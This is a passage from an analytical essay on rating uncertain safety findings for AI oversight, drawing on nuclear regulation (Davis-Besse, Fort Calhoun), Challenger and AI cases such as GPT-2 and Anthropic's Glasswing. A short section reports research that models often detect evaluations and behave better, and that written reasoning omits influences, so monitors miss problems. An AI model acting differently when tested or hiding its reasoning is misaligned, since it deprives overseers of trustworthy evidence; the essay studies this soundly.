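People may also stop believing whoever issues the warnings. In March 2002, the US government introduced a five-colour scale for the national terrorism threat. The level never fell below yellow, the middle colour.

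In 2009 the Homeland Security Advisory System Task Force, which the government had asked to review the scale, concluded that the public was at best indifferent to it and that at worst there was "a disturbing lack of public confidence". The members were evenly split on whether to keep the colours. In January 2011, Thomas and Ryan reported in *DHS to Scrap Color Code Terror Alerts by April* that the government would replace the scale with more specific alerts.

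The panel thought the level went up more easily than it came down, and proposed returning it automatically to "guarded" within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it higher. But the panel also criticised alerts that covered the whole country, gave little detail and didn't tell people what to do. Any of these faults could have made people indifferent, even if every alert had been justified. Governments and companies, which had prepared specific measures for each level, found the system more useful than the public did. A developer who receives a severe rating with a clear explanation and a list of repairs is more like those governments and companies than like the public.

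The Safety Case Forum describes a smaller example from the British nuclear industry. Analysts at one site overestimated the radiation from fuel on a ramp, so the operator installed an interlock, a device to keep the door to the area locked when the radiation was high. To test it, staff brought fuel up the ramp, and the door still opened. The interlock was working, but the radiation was too weak to trigger it or to be a real concern for the workers.

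The guide warns that such an event can discredit the whole safety case process. This is plausible because the workers saw for themselves that the analysts had been wrong, but the guide gives no evidence that anyone at the site took later warnings less seriously.

In another of its examples, specialists spent four weeks studying whether packages of self-heating radioactive material would leak if the ventilation failed, and replied that they couldn't prove a leak was impossible. The safety team treated this as a reason to assume a leak. Several weeks later, the team was planning an extra fan with its own generator, strict operating instructions and an annual emergency drill. A more detailed analysis then showed that no leak could reasonably occur. The specialists' first answer had been correct, but the safety team couldn't tell from it how likely a leak was. A severe rating for an AI fault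 can mislead a developer in the same way if the auditor means only that nobody could rule out serious harm.

### Have AI developers cried wolf?

Critics have accused AI developers of overstating risks since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations in bulk. Some researchers called the fears exaggerated or accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

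A precaution isn't a mistake merely because no harm follows. OpenAI had to decide based on what it knew in February. A developer that takes ten precautions, each against a 10% chance of harm, should expect about nine to look unnecessary afterwards. The precaution may also be the reason nothing happened, so the absence of misuse while OpenAI was withholding the full model was only weak evidence that the model was safe.

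This defence has limits. After OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, anyone could use it, and the flood of fake text the company had feared did not follow. That is much better evidence that the risk was low, although nobody had it in February. A long record can also count against a developer. If a company warns that each of 50 models has a 10% chance of causing serious harm, and then releases them all without the precaution, there is only about a 0.5% chance that none will cause serious harm, assuming its estimates are right and the cases are independent. If none does, people would have good reason to discount the company's next warning.

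Developers rarely give the numbers needed to check whether a severe rating was unfounded. When Anthropic and OpenAI applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent in 2025, they said only that they couldn't rule out a dangerous capability. Harmless use of the models with those safeguards on can't show that they were wrong, so it wouldn't be fair to count either case as a false alarm or as a success.

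The 2026 dispute over Mythos involves more data. Anthropic delayed the model's rollout in April because it was worried about misuse, according to a Fortune report quoted in beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Its Project Glasswing programme gave selected companies and open-source developers early access so they could find and repair flaws in important software first.

Seven months later, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) argued that the results did not live up to this. VulnCheck had found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had exploited only two of them. Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings in open-source software and marked only 217 as fixed.

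KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared these criticisms with Anthropic's figures and found that some were accurate while others were based on a misreading of the data. The ledger covers only flaws that Anthropic itself reported to open-source projects, so it leaves out those that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly repaired in their own products. A reported flaw may also remain unrepaired because the maintainers haven't got to it yet, rather than because it was a false alarm.

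The figure of two exploited flaws is also hard to interpret. It is about 0.5% of the CVEs credited to Anthropic, compared with 1.4% for CVEs in general. The lower rate could mean that the flaws were unimportant, or that Glasswing got them repaired before attackers found them. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the flaws with similar ones that nobody had repaired early.

VulnCheck's strongest evidence of false alarms comes from curl, whose maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner did not describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported that 94.2% of its findings were genuine. At curl, at most 44% were, still well above the 26% for best-estimate ratings in the invented example. But 34 reports from one project can't establish the rate for other projects.

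The general danger that Anthropic warned about was real. Google has since identified an attacker with an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, and it believes the exploit was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it on a large scale, and Google thinks it may have prevented this. This doesn't show that releasing Mythos in April would have led to similar attacks.

None of these figures measures trust. VulnCheck assessed how useful Anthropic's findings were, and a maintainer can find a report useless without becoming less likely to read the next one. The actions of large institutions in 2026, seven years after GPT-2, suggest that many still take such warnings seriously. Hendrix and Faler's *Bugmageddon?* (2026) reports that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, and that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in a single monthly update. It also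 describes a wave of outages in November, which suggested that some organisations were patching so fast that they broke their own systems.

Banks and software companies have security staff who can check a warning before acting on it. Legislators and members of the public mostly can't, so they rely more on the developer's record and may have reacted differently. Researchers could test this by showing people the same warning from developers with different records of false alarms and comparing how many act on it.

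## Which serious hazards did best estimates miss, and why?

The strongest reason to rate an uncertain finding high is that careful analysts have sometimes judged a hazard small when it was large. The best-documented example is Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the risk of letting the plant run a few weeks past an inspection deadline. The estimate was reasonable for the danger it covered, but the analysts had left out a worse fault in the plant.

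### The estimate for Davis-Besse

Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid of a reactor vessel and hold the mechanisms that drive the control rods. In 2001 workers found cracked nozzles at Oconee, a plant in South Carolina. If a crack ran far enough around a nozzle, the pressure inside the vessel could eject the nozzle, and cooling water would escape through the hole. The NRC asked the operators of similar reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31 or explain why they could wait. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled its Davis-Besse reactor at the end of March.

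GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports in *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) that all six other reactors of the same make had cracked nozzles and leaks, and that a FirstEnergy manager agreed Davis-Besse probably did too. The plant's operating rules allowed no such leak. According to GAO, the NRC believed it needed direct proof of a leak to order a shutdown on those grounds, but nobody could get proof without shutting the plant down. The NRC later denied that legal doubts had held it back. It drafted a shutdown order on other grounds, then dropped it when FirstEnergy offered to shut the reactor down on February 16 and take some precautions in the meantime, such as running it slightly cooler.

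The NRC estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would eject, and multiplied this by FirstEnergy's figure of 1 in 370 for the chance that an ejection would damage the core. The resulting risk estimate was 5.4 in 100,000 per year, or about 5 in a million for the seven extra weeks.

Three engineering professors who reviewed the calculation for GAO had trouble finding out where the 1 in 50 came from until the NRC told them in February 2004. FirstEnergy had estimated about 1 in 390. NRC analysts refused to assume that earlier inspections would have caught the cracks, which raised the figure to 1 in 29. One analyst then lowered it to 1 in 50 to "reflect best estimate rather than 75 percentile fracture mechanics".

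That last change was less than twofold, but it may have mattered. The NRC's guidance generally rules out a change to a plant that adds 1 in 100,000 or more to its yearly risk of core damage. Averaged over a year, seven weeks at the higher figure would have added 1.2 in 100,000, which is above that limit, while seven weeks at the lower figure would have added 0.7 in 100,000.

### What the estimate left out

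After the shutdown, FirstEnergy discovered a cavity the size of a pineapple in the vessel's lid. Boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten through six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining kept the water in. The lining was about a fifth of an inch thick at that spot and was not designed to hold the pressure. It had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking.

The NRC had calculated only the risk from cracks running around a nozzle, but the water had leaked mainly through cracks running along its length, which are less likely to break the nozzle off. FirstEnergy had also left the four nozzles at the centre of the lid out of its calculation as not susceptible to cracking, and three of them turned out to be cracked.

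NRC staff knew about the acid but thought the water was so hot that it would flash into steam and leave harmless dry crystals. GAO's reviewers thought the staff should have known better. French plants had identified this kind of corrosion during the previous decade, and an American industry institute had published tests of it in 1998. An NRC official said the agency hadn't considered the tests because the institute had never formally submitted its report. The institute replied that the NRC charges a fee for submissions. At the plant, an engineer had shown the NRC's resident inspector a photograph of rust streaks on the lid, but the inspector did not recognise what they meant.

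In May 2003 the NRC rated the damage Red. According to its *Final Significance Determination for a Red Finding* (2003), the cavity alone added more than 1 in 10,000 per year to the risk. The risk from the crack around one nozzle was between the low end of Yellow and the low end of Red. That range includes the 2001 estimate of 5.4 in 100,000, so the analysts had been roughly right about the cracks.

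FirstEnergy accepted the Red rating but objected to the NRC's assumption that the cavity might have grown by seven inches a year, saying this was a bound and not a realistic average. The NRC agreed that it was an upper bound. It had used both a high and a low rate because too little was known to choose the most probable one.

A more conservative version of the 2001 calculation would still have missed the cavity, because analysts could have used the 95th percentile for the growth of every crack and learned nothing about corrosion. Asking for the plausible worst case might have helped, but only if someone involved had known about the French plants or the industry's tests.

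### Faults that make each other worse

Davis-Besse had two other serious faults. In an accident, debris could have clogged the sump, a pit from which pumps recirculate spilled cooling water, and could also have damaged the high-pressure pumps. The NRC rated the faults separately, as the SDP usually requires, giving the sump fault a Yellow and the pump fault a White.

The NRC (2004) then analysed all the faults together and estimated a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage during the year before the shutdown, more than a hundred times the yearly risk it had calculated in 2001. It kept the 2004 estimate in its *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005). The damaged lid added more risk than either of the other faults alone, but the combined risk was much higher than the separate ratings suggested.

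Two faults that look minor when rated separately can be serious together because their effects multiply. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a large leak, and its backup cooling fails once in 1,000 leaks. One fault raises the chance of a leak to 1 in 100, and another raises the backup's failure rate to 1 in 10. Either fault alone adds just under 1 in 100,000 per year to the risk and is rated White. Together they bring the risk to 1 in 1,000 per year, which is well into Red. Separate ratings are useful for deciding how badly the operator performed in each case, but someone also has to calculate the plant's risk with both faults present.

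At Davis-Besse, debris threatened both the sump and the pumps, so treating their failures as independent would have understated the risk.

### GAO's criticism and the NRC's reply

GAO criticised the NRC for keeping poor records of its decision and for not working out how uncertain the estimate was. NRC staff told the reviewers their results were accurate "to within a factor of 2 or 3" but gave no basis for this. GAO also argued that the estimate, although too low, still exceeded the risk the agency normally accepts.

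The NRC (2004) replied that GAO had used the wrong number. The figure of 5.4 in 100,000 was for a plant that ran a whole year without an inspection, which nobody had proposed. Seven weeks without one added only about 5 in a million when averaged over the year, which was within the guidelines. GAO's reviewers called this averaging unusual. The NRC has the stronger argument, since it also averages over a year when it rates findings. But its estimate left out the corrosion, so the correct arithmetic was of little use.

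On the corrosion, the NRC replied that it had relied on FirstEnergy's information and understood that workers had cleaned the lid during earlier shutdowns. The six similar plants with leaks had shown no corrosion. The agency also pointed out that a shutdown on December 31 would have revealed the same cavity. Waiting exposed people to seven more weeks of risk but did not create the hazard, so the agency's point is fair about the decision to wait, though it doesn't make the estimate any better.

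The people who made the estimates also had reasons to want low ones. FirstEnergy stood to lose money from an early shutdown. The company's own investigation later concluded that managers had put too much emphasis on production and not enough on safety, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*. The NRC's inspector general found that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the expense. The NRC (2003) rejected that finding, and GAO found no records that could settle the matter.

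The way managers asked for opinions may have made doubts harder to express. At the decisive meeting, three staff members objected when a manager asked whether they could accept the later date. He then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to run until then, and nobody did. Someone who doesn't know whether a plant is safe can honestly answer no to both questions. In *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (Long, 2003), a senior NRC risk analyst complained that others had misdescribed how far he disagreed and why.

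### Fort Calhoun and the 2011 flood

NRC inspectors found that Fort Calhoun, a nuclear plant beside the Missouri River in Nebraska, had an inadequate strategy for coping with floods, and in 2010 the NRC rated the finding Yellow. *Atomic Speedometers* (Lochbaum, 2015) reports that the owner's estimate of the added risk was about 38 times lower than the NRC's. That estimate would have given the finding the lower rating of White or Green. At first glance, events seem to have proved the higher rating right.

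The added risk from a weak flood defence depends mainly on how often the river rises higher than the defence can hold, and how likely the staff are to keep the reactor core cool when it does. Floods that high are too rare for analysts to estimate their frequency by counting past ones, and nobody can stage one to test how the staff would respond. Analysts can therefore agree about the condition of the defences and still reach very different ratings.

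Workers then obtained more portable pumps, made new plates to keep out water up to 1,014 feet above sea level, and checked their sandbagging equipment, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC In Action*. The river flooded the site in June 2011 and crested at about 1,007 feet, seven feet below the plates' limit.

The flood showed that high water at the site was a real danger, but it barely tested the rating. It did not show how often the river would rise several feet higher. It also did not show how the staff would have coped with the old defences, because the reactor was already shut down and they had equipment they had lacked in 2010. KIOS's *NRC Confirms Serious Safety Threat Findings at Fort Calhoun Station* (2012) reported that the plant received a Red finding for an electrical fire that June, not for the flood.

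The flood is more informative about the rule that used to require operators to shut the reactor down at a river level of 1,009 feet. The river crested below that level in 2011, so the rule would not have required a shutdown. The NRC (2014) later approved a lower limit of 1,004 feet and traced the change to concerns its inspectors had raised in 2010.

### Plant owners' estimates

Like Fort Calhoun's owner, other plant owners gave lower estimates than the NRC. Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, made 12 comparisons between owners' and the NRC's estimates for serious findings since 2000. The NRC's figure was higher every time, typically by a factor of about ten, which is one full colour in the NRC's ratings.

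| Finding | NRC's estimate divided by the owner's |
|---|---|
| Oconee, standby shutdown equipment | 2 |
| Indian Point 2, steam generator leak | 4 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, flooding | 7 |
| Fort Calhoun, flooding | 38 |
| Monticello, flooding | 40 |
| Watts Bar, flooding | nearly 800 |

Three of the four largest differences concern floods, for which there are few data to limit disagreement. Owners also clearly benefit from a lower colour, since a higher one brings more inspections.

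But the comparison can't show that owners are biased, because Lochbaum set out to examine findings that the NRC had rated Yellow or Red. If the NRC and the owners both made random errors, findings whose risk the NRC overestimated would be more likely to be rated Yellow or Red, so the NRC's estimates in that group would tend to be higher than the owners' even if nobody was biased. A fair comparison would include findings rated Green, some of which might have worried the owner more than the NRC. The list also includes a faulty electrical switch at Fort Calhoun that the NRC first rated Yellow but finally rated White, according to the NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a White Finding*.

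Lochbaum concludes that the models are useless for decisions until their results agree better. That conclusion is too strong for a finding that both sides place in the same band, but it's reasonable for the flood findings. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's figure for nozzle ejection was almost eight times FirstEnergy's, yet the agency still missed the main hazard, because an independent estimate doesn't help much if both sides leave out the same thing.

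### The Space Shuttle

NASA had much less experience with the Space Shuttle than the NRC had with reactors. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of *Challenger*, reported that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose only one.

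*Challenger* was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, but only 1 in 4,000 if it is 1 in 100,000, as managers had estimated. The accident was therefore strong evidence against the managers' figure, though one accident was not enough to tell whether the true risk was 1 in 100 or higher.

Near the end of the shuttle programme in 2011, NASA analysts used what they had since learned to recalculate the risk of the early flights, and got roughly 1 in 10. If that is right, even the engineers had been far too optimistic. The estimate may be somewhat high, because the first 24 flights all returned safely, and at 1 in 10 there was only an 8% chance of that. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

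Feynman thought officials had treated earlier successes as proof of safety. Hot gas had eroded some of the rubber seals in the booster rockets, in one case to a third of the depth at which a seal failed in a test. Officials described this as a safety factor of three. But the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the damage was a sign that nobody fully understood them. Staff at Davis-Besse likewise got used to seeing deposits of boric acid.

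*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares engineers' warnings before *Challenger* with warnings about AI. The engineers had no large statistical trials either, so they had to base their estimates partly on judgment. The essay argues that people who must choose have to work with such estimates. The Shuttle case supports this, since the engineers' judgment was much better than the managers' number.

### When the reasoning itself may be wrong

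An analyst can allow for a possible oversight without knowing what it is. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk *if the argument behind it is sound*. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. The overall risk is

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The overall risk is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the possibility of a flawed argument, so even a much smaller figure in the report would not bring the overall risk below 1 in a million.

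Mistakes are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also describe a safety analysis for a particle collider in New York that put the probability of one danger below 2 in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument had a 0.3% chance of being flawed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives a more extreme example, in which a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup> for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, although no chain of human reasoning is that reliable.

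The same reasoning can change a rating, and it matters most for the ratings that look safest. Suppose an analyst calculates that a reactor fault adds a risk of 1 in 10 million per year, which is Green. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis has missed something important, and the added risk would then be 1 in 1,000, the overall figure is just over 1 in 100,000, which is Yellow. The same doubt would only raise the mean for the invented filter gap from 1.9 to 2.9 in 100,000, leaving it Yellow.

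It doesn't conflict with the NRC's rule against deliberate bias, which covers errors that are equally likely in either direction. An estimate of 1 in a billion can be too low by much more than it can be too high.

The weak point is the estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. Bishop and colleagues' bound assumed the worst case, in which a safeguard would always fail. Ord and colleagues allow a smaller number, but the result then depends heavily on which number the analyst picks. A flaw also doesn't necessarily mean that the danger is greater. Two researchers found a gap in the collider argument after the machine had been running for five years. When they corrected it, they put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original limit.

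Conservative inputs don't solve the problem, as Davis-Besse showed, because they don't correct flaws in the argument. A second argument that relies on different assumptions helps more, since both would have to be wrong for an assessment to miss the hazard. The two arguments must be independent, though. FirstEnergy's and the NRC's weren't, because their calculations shared a model of how cracks grow and neither included corrosion.

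### Do estimates of AI risk run low?

The clearest case of an omission is Anthropic's February 2026 risk assessment, which overlooked the feedback platforms where the company's filters were off. As at Davis-Besse, the assessors left out part of the system rather than getting a number slightly wrong.

Tests may also understate what a model can do, as OpenAI assumed with ChatGPT agent, because users have far longer than testers to find better ways to use it. Small shortfalls compound as conservative bounds do, but they lower the estimate of risk instead of raising it. If an attack has three steps and testing reveals half of the model's true success rate on each, multiplying the results gives one-eighth of the true overall rate.

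Some models can tell that they are being tested, and may behave better than they would in ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from real use far better than chance, though not as well as people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that this had become more common and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. Nuclear engineers have never had to correct for this problem, because a reactor pump works the same way whether or not it is being tested.

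Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that the reasoning that models write out before they answer often omitted things that had influenced the answer. Overseers who read this reasoning to look for such behaviour could therefore miss it. If models come to do more of their reasoning without writing it down, a clean transcript will be weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, and an auditor who relies on clean transcripts could rate a fault in a model's controls too low.

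Other errors make risk estimates too high. A model may have seen the test questions during training, which makes it look more capable than it is. Written tests also leave out practical difficulties, such as the laboratory skills a novice would need. An auditor who multiplies several worst-case estimates together can easily overstate the risk by more than a weak test understates it.

A low estimate based on a model's behavior in tests probably needs some upward correction, but nobody has measured how much. The correction matters only for the parts of a rating that depend on those tests. For example, weak testing might hide how much the model could have helped an attacker during a filter gap, but not how long the gap lasted or how many people had access.

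### How often are low ratings wrong?

Davis-Besse and *Challenger* are well known because something went wrong. Correct low ratings get little attention, so a list of famous failures can't show how often best estimates fail. NRC officials told GAO that they made about 1,500 licensing decisions a year with the same process they used for Davis-Besse. One bad miss among thousands of decisions could mean the process works well.

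It could also mean that most misses are never discovered. FirstEnergy found the cavity only because it was inspecting the nozzles for cracks. If the lining had held until someone replaced the lid for other reasons, the 2001 estimate might have looked sound.

In 2004 the NRC counted 18 events since 1979 that raised the chance of core damage by more than 1 in 1,000. One was the accident at Three Mile Island, where much of the core melted. If each of the other 17 had carried the same 6 in 1,000 risk as Davis-Besse, there would still have been a 90% chance that none damaged a core. The lack of further accidents is therefore almost no evidence about whether those estimates were too high or too low.

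Estimating the error rate fairly would require a random sample of all findings, including the Green ones, with the original estimates and the reasons for them. Analysts who didn't know the original colours would investigate each fault again, using any evidence found since, and count the ratings that were too high as well as those that were too low. The sample would need to be large, because even if they re-examined 100 Green findings and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 15 of the roughly 500 findings that the NRC screened as Green in the year to September 2002.

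Ord and colleagues also suggest checking a model by comparing its predictions with smaller, more common events, as Siu and colleagues did with reactor fires. AI developers could do the same by recording, before each test or release, how many misuse attempts they expect and how many will get past each safeguard, then publishing the actual numbers.

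## How can one rating procedure use both a bound and a best estimate?

An overseer can use a bound for some decisions and a best estimate for others. For example, it can close findings that are minor even at their bounds and rate the rest at their best estimates. It can also report both numbers, start with the bound and switch to the best estimate on a fixed date, or keep the bound until the developer produces evidence against it. These procedures prevent different mistakes and can fail in different ways.

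### Screening at the bound and rating at the estimate

The NRC's SDP uses this design and realistically evaluates any finding that doesn't screen out as Green. The bound makes it unlikely that a serious finding is closed early, and the realistic evaluation keeps less serious findings from being over-rated.

Drouin and colleagues describe how to screen risks that a reactor model leaves out, and most of their advice also applies to AI safety findings. The analyst starts by assuming the worst credible outcome and the highest credible likelihood. An outcome is credible if relevant experts can believe it and it has a sound technical basis. If the resulting risk is too high to dismiss, the analyst tries less extreme but still conservative assumptions. For example, the analyst might first assume that operators always make a particular mistake, then assume only that they are more likely to make it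 than the evidence suggests. If the risk is still too high, the analyst does a limited but realistic analysis.

A screen fails if the analyst overlooks the worst case. An analysis of pipe breaks between 8 and 24 inches wide isn't a bound if a smaller or larger break could do more damage. A screening result can also go out of date. Analysts may dismiss tornadoes because a barrier protects the equipment, but that reasoning fails once workers move the barrier. An auditor who closes a finding about a faulty filter because the model is too weak to help an attacker has to reopen it if the developer puts a stronger model behind the same filter.

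Many small risks can also add up. Drouin and colleagues suggest that analysts dismiss an accident sequence only if it contributes less than 1% of a hazard's total risk, and all the dismissed sequences together contribute less than 5%. The combined limit takes precedence, so analysts can't split a large risk into pieces small enough to ignore. An AI overseer would need a similar rule. If a developer reported the hypothetical three-week filter gap as 21 one-day gaps, each would have a mean risk of 0.9 in a million and be rated Green, although the whole gap is rated Yellow.

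### When almost nothing screens out

The filter gap fails the screen with either upper bound. Multiplying the three inputs' 95th percentiles gives 1 in 1,000, which is Red, and the 95th percentile of the product is 5.4 in 100,000, which is Yellow. The auditor therefore has to evaluate the finding, and rates it Yellow based on its mean of 1.9 in 100,000. If the auditor had screened with the median, 1 in a million, they would have closed the finding as Green.

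If most AI findings are this uncertain, screening saves little work. The NRC could evaluate findings carefully because its quick checks left only 14 in one year. An overseer with enough analysts for 14 findings could not evaluate hundreds as carefully.

Part of the problem comes from compounding conservative inputs, which is avoidable. For example, a finding might have three inputs as uncertain as the filter's but a mean risk of 1 in 10 million, a tenth of the upper limit for Green. Multiplying the inputs' 95th percentiles gives about 5 in a million, which is above that limit, so the finding stays open. The 95th percentile of the product is only about 3 in 10 million, so an auditor who calculates the bound correctly can close the finding.

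Auditors can close some findings even when nobody can defend a probability distribution for the inputs. Drouin and colleagues allow analysts to dismiss a hazard that can't affect the plant, such as an avalanche in a desert. An auditor could likewise close a filter fault that affected only the developer's own test accounts.

Analysts may also dismiss a risk if another risk is at least a hundred times more frequent and its consequences are at least as bad. This comparison can work even when both frequencies are unknown. For example, with the same traffic, a one-hour gap in the same filter exposes the public to about a five-hundredth as many attempts as the three-week gap, however many attackers there are. The auditor can treat the risk added by the shorter gap as negligible, unless someone knew about that gap and timed an attack to match. If too many findings remain, the overseer will have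 to roughly estimate their means and evaluate the highest first.

### A level with a range

A rater can also give a band together with a statement of how uncertain it is. This makes it harder to mistake a guess for a measurement. If the filter's inputs are independent, the auditor's distribution gives these chances for the true risk:

| Colour | Chance that the true risk is in this band |
|---|---|
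| Green | 50% |
| White | 33% |
| Yellow | 14% |
| Red | 3% |

The mean falls in the Yellow band because it is meant to account for rare high values, even though there is an 83% chance that the true risk belongs in a lower band. A developer might conclude from the 83% that the rating is probably wrong, so the overseer would have to explain how the mean works every time.

McClellan and North, who sat on the same committee as Finkel, argued for ranges in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment* (1994). They thought Finkel's traveller would rather have a range of times than a single number. If she knew that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, with a 20% chance of a 10- to 30-minute delay and less than a 5% chance of taking over an hour, she could choose her own margin. When a risk is either high or zero depending on which theory is right, McClellan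 and North would report both possibilities and their probabilities, because an average would hide that research could settle the question.

Words convey such numbers poorly. In 1951 US intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped lead the office responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as at least 90%, and grades its confidence in the evidence separately. But in experiments led by the psychologist David Budescu, readers took "very likely" to mean much less than 90%, though they came closer when the number was printed beside the words. These results concern words for likelihood, and readers may misread grades of confidence in different ways.

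It helps to rate likelihood and confidence separately, because someone can be unsure of a probability without thinking it low. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls it a realistic possibility that AI-enabled coordination would increase the harm from catastrophic terrorism, but also calls this its most uncertain pathway. A reader who saw only "low confidence" might wrongly take it to mean "unlikely".

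A range also lets people pick the end that suits them. The developer can quote the 50% chance of Green, while its critics can quote the 3% chance of Red. The overseer can limit this by deciding in advance which number it will use for each decision, such as using the mean to rank repairs.

### A high rating with an expiry date

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave people unprotected. A provisional rating is one way to act early without settling the matter. On the first day, the auditor rates the finding at its bound, and the overseer orders measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as preserving logs and having staff check suspicious requests. The overseer also lists the facts that could change the rating and sets a date for the auditor to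 rate the finding again, this time at the mean, using whatever evidence is available by then.

The NRC already does part of this. Where appropriate, its preliminary results identify the information from the operator that could change or confirm them.

For the filter gap, a provisional rating at the 95th percentile of the product would add nothing, because it would be Yellow, the same as at the mean. An auditor could still justify a provisional Red, because the 95th percentile is Red if the inputs are moderately correlated, and nobody knows on the first day whether they are. If that rating later expired and a rating at the median replaced it, the gap would go from Red to Green without any new evidence. The final rating should therefore use the mean.

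Logs of what people asked during the gap, or tests of the safeguards that were still working, could change the final rating. The table is for cases where the auditor has found no reason to think the inputs are correlated.

| What the auditor learns | Mean added risk | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1.9 in 100,000 | Yellow |
| A log review that would catch 90% of attempts finds none | at most 1.9 in a million | White |
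| The logs show one attempt, but the model's replies are missing | 7 in 100,000 | Yellow |
| The logs show one attempt that got past the remaining safeguards | 2.7 in 1,000 | Red |
| Twenty realistic test attacks on the remaining safeguards all fail | 8 in a million | White |
| One in five of a large number of test attacks succeeds | 1.4 in 10,000 | Red |

The auditor first estimated the average chance of getting past the remaining safeguards at 2.7%. Twenty failed attacks reduce it to about 1.2%, which is below the 1.4% threshold for a White rating. A chance above 14% would make the rating Red. If the log review also finds nothing, the combined evidence lowers the risk to at most 0.8 in a million, which is Green.

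This works only if the tests are realistic. Each should be a full attempt by a skilled person who can keep rephrasing requests, as an attacker would. The auditor also can't assume that the remaining safeguards work as designed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that many controls for advanced AI have no record of sustained use.

A provisional rating risks becoming permanent, as Anthropic's precautions for Claude Opus 4 did when they became the minimum for later models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) shows that OpenAI was also still treating its new models as High in biology in April 2026, and that research had not settled whether such ratings were right. In Anthropic's trials, expert help from Opus 4 multiplied scores on laboratory plans by 1.82, and help from Opus 4.5 multiplied them by 1.97, but Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less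 helpful. The trials were small, and the differences could be due to chance.

A fixed date prevents this drift, but it could tempt a developer to wait until the rating expires. Using the mean reduces that temptation, because the mean stays high while uncertainty remains. In the filter case, a developer that provides nothing still has a Yellow when the Red expires. If the developer has logs and refuses to share them, the overseer has good reason to keep the Red.

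### A high default that evidence can lower

Finkel wanted the EPA to keep its cautious assumptions until there was persuasive evidence against them. Scientists would first decide which theories were plausible, and the agency would adopt the one that generally gave the highest risk estimate. Analysts would then estimate the uncertainty in that theory's inputs and compare the results with any available data on people. The agency would switch to a theory that gave a lower estimate only if knowledgeable scientists generally agreed that the more cautious theories were no longer plausible. Finkel chose general agreement as the standard to prevent a single dissenter from blocking a change or a single new paper from forcing one.

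In AI safety, an overseer could presume that a capable attacker used every gap in a filter until the developer showed otherwise. This guards against rating a finding too low when the developer holds most of the evidence.

McClellan and North accepted cautious defaults but thought Finkel's test for replacing them was too hard to pass. Under that test, a default could stay in place just because it was plausible, even if another theory had much better support. They expected this to discourage research that might lead to the default being replaced.

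McClellan and North's example was formaldehyde. The default method gave an upper bound of 1.6 in 100 for the risk of cancer from breathing it at one part per million. Researchers then measured how much of the chemical reached the relevant tissue in rats, which lowered the bound to 2.8 in 1,000. Measurements in monkeys lowered it to 3.3 in 10,000, about a fiftieth of the original figure. The true risk could have been zero throughout, so the research mainly ruled out high values. When the old and new methods are both plausible, McClellan and North would give the decision-maker both results.

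They also objected that if an assessment produces only one cautious number, whoever chooses the assumptions effectively sets the policy. They thought the agency should set its defaults openly and let managers override them if the managers take responsibility for doing so.

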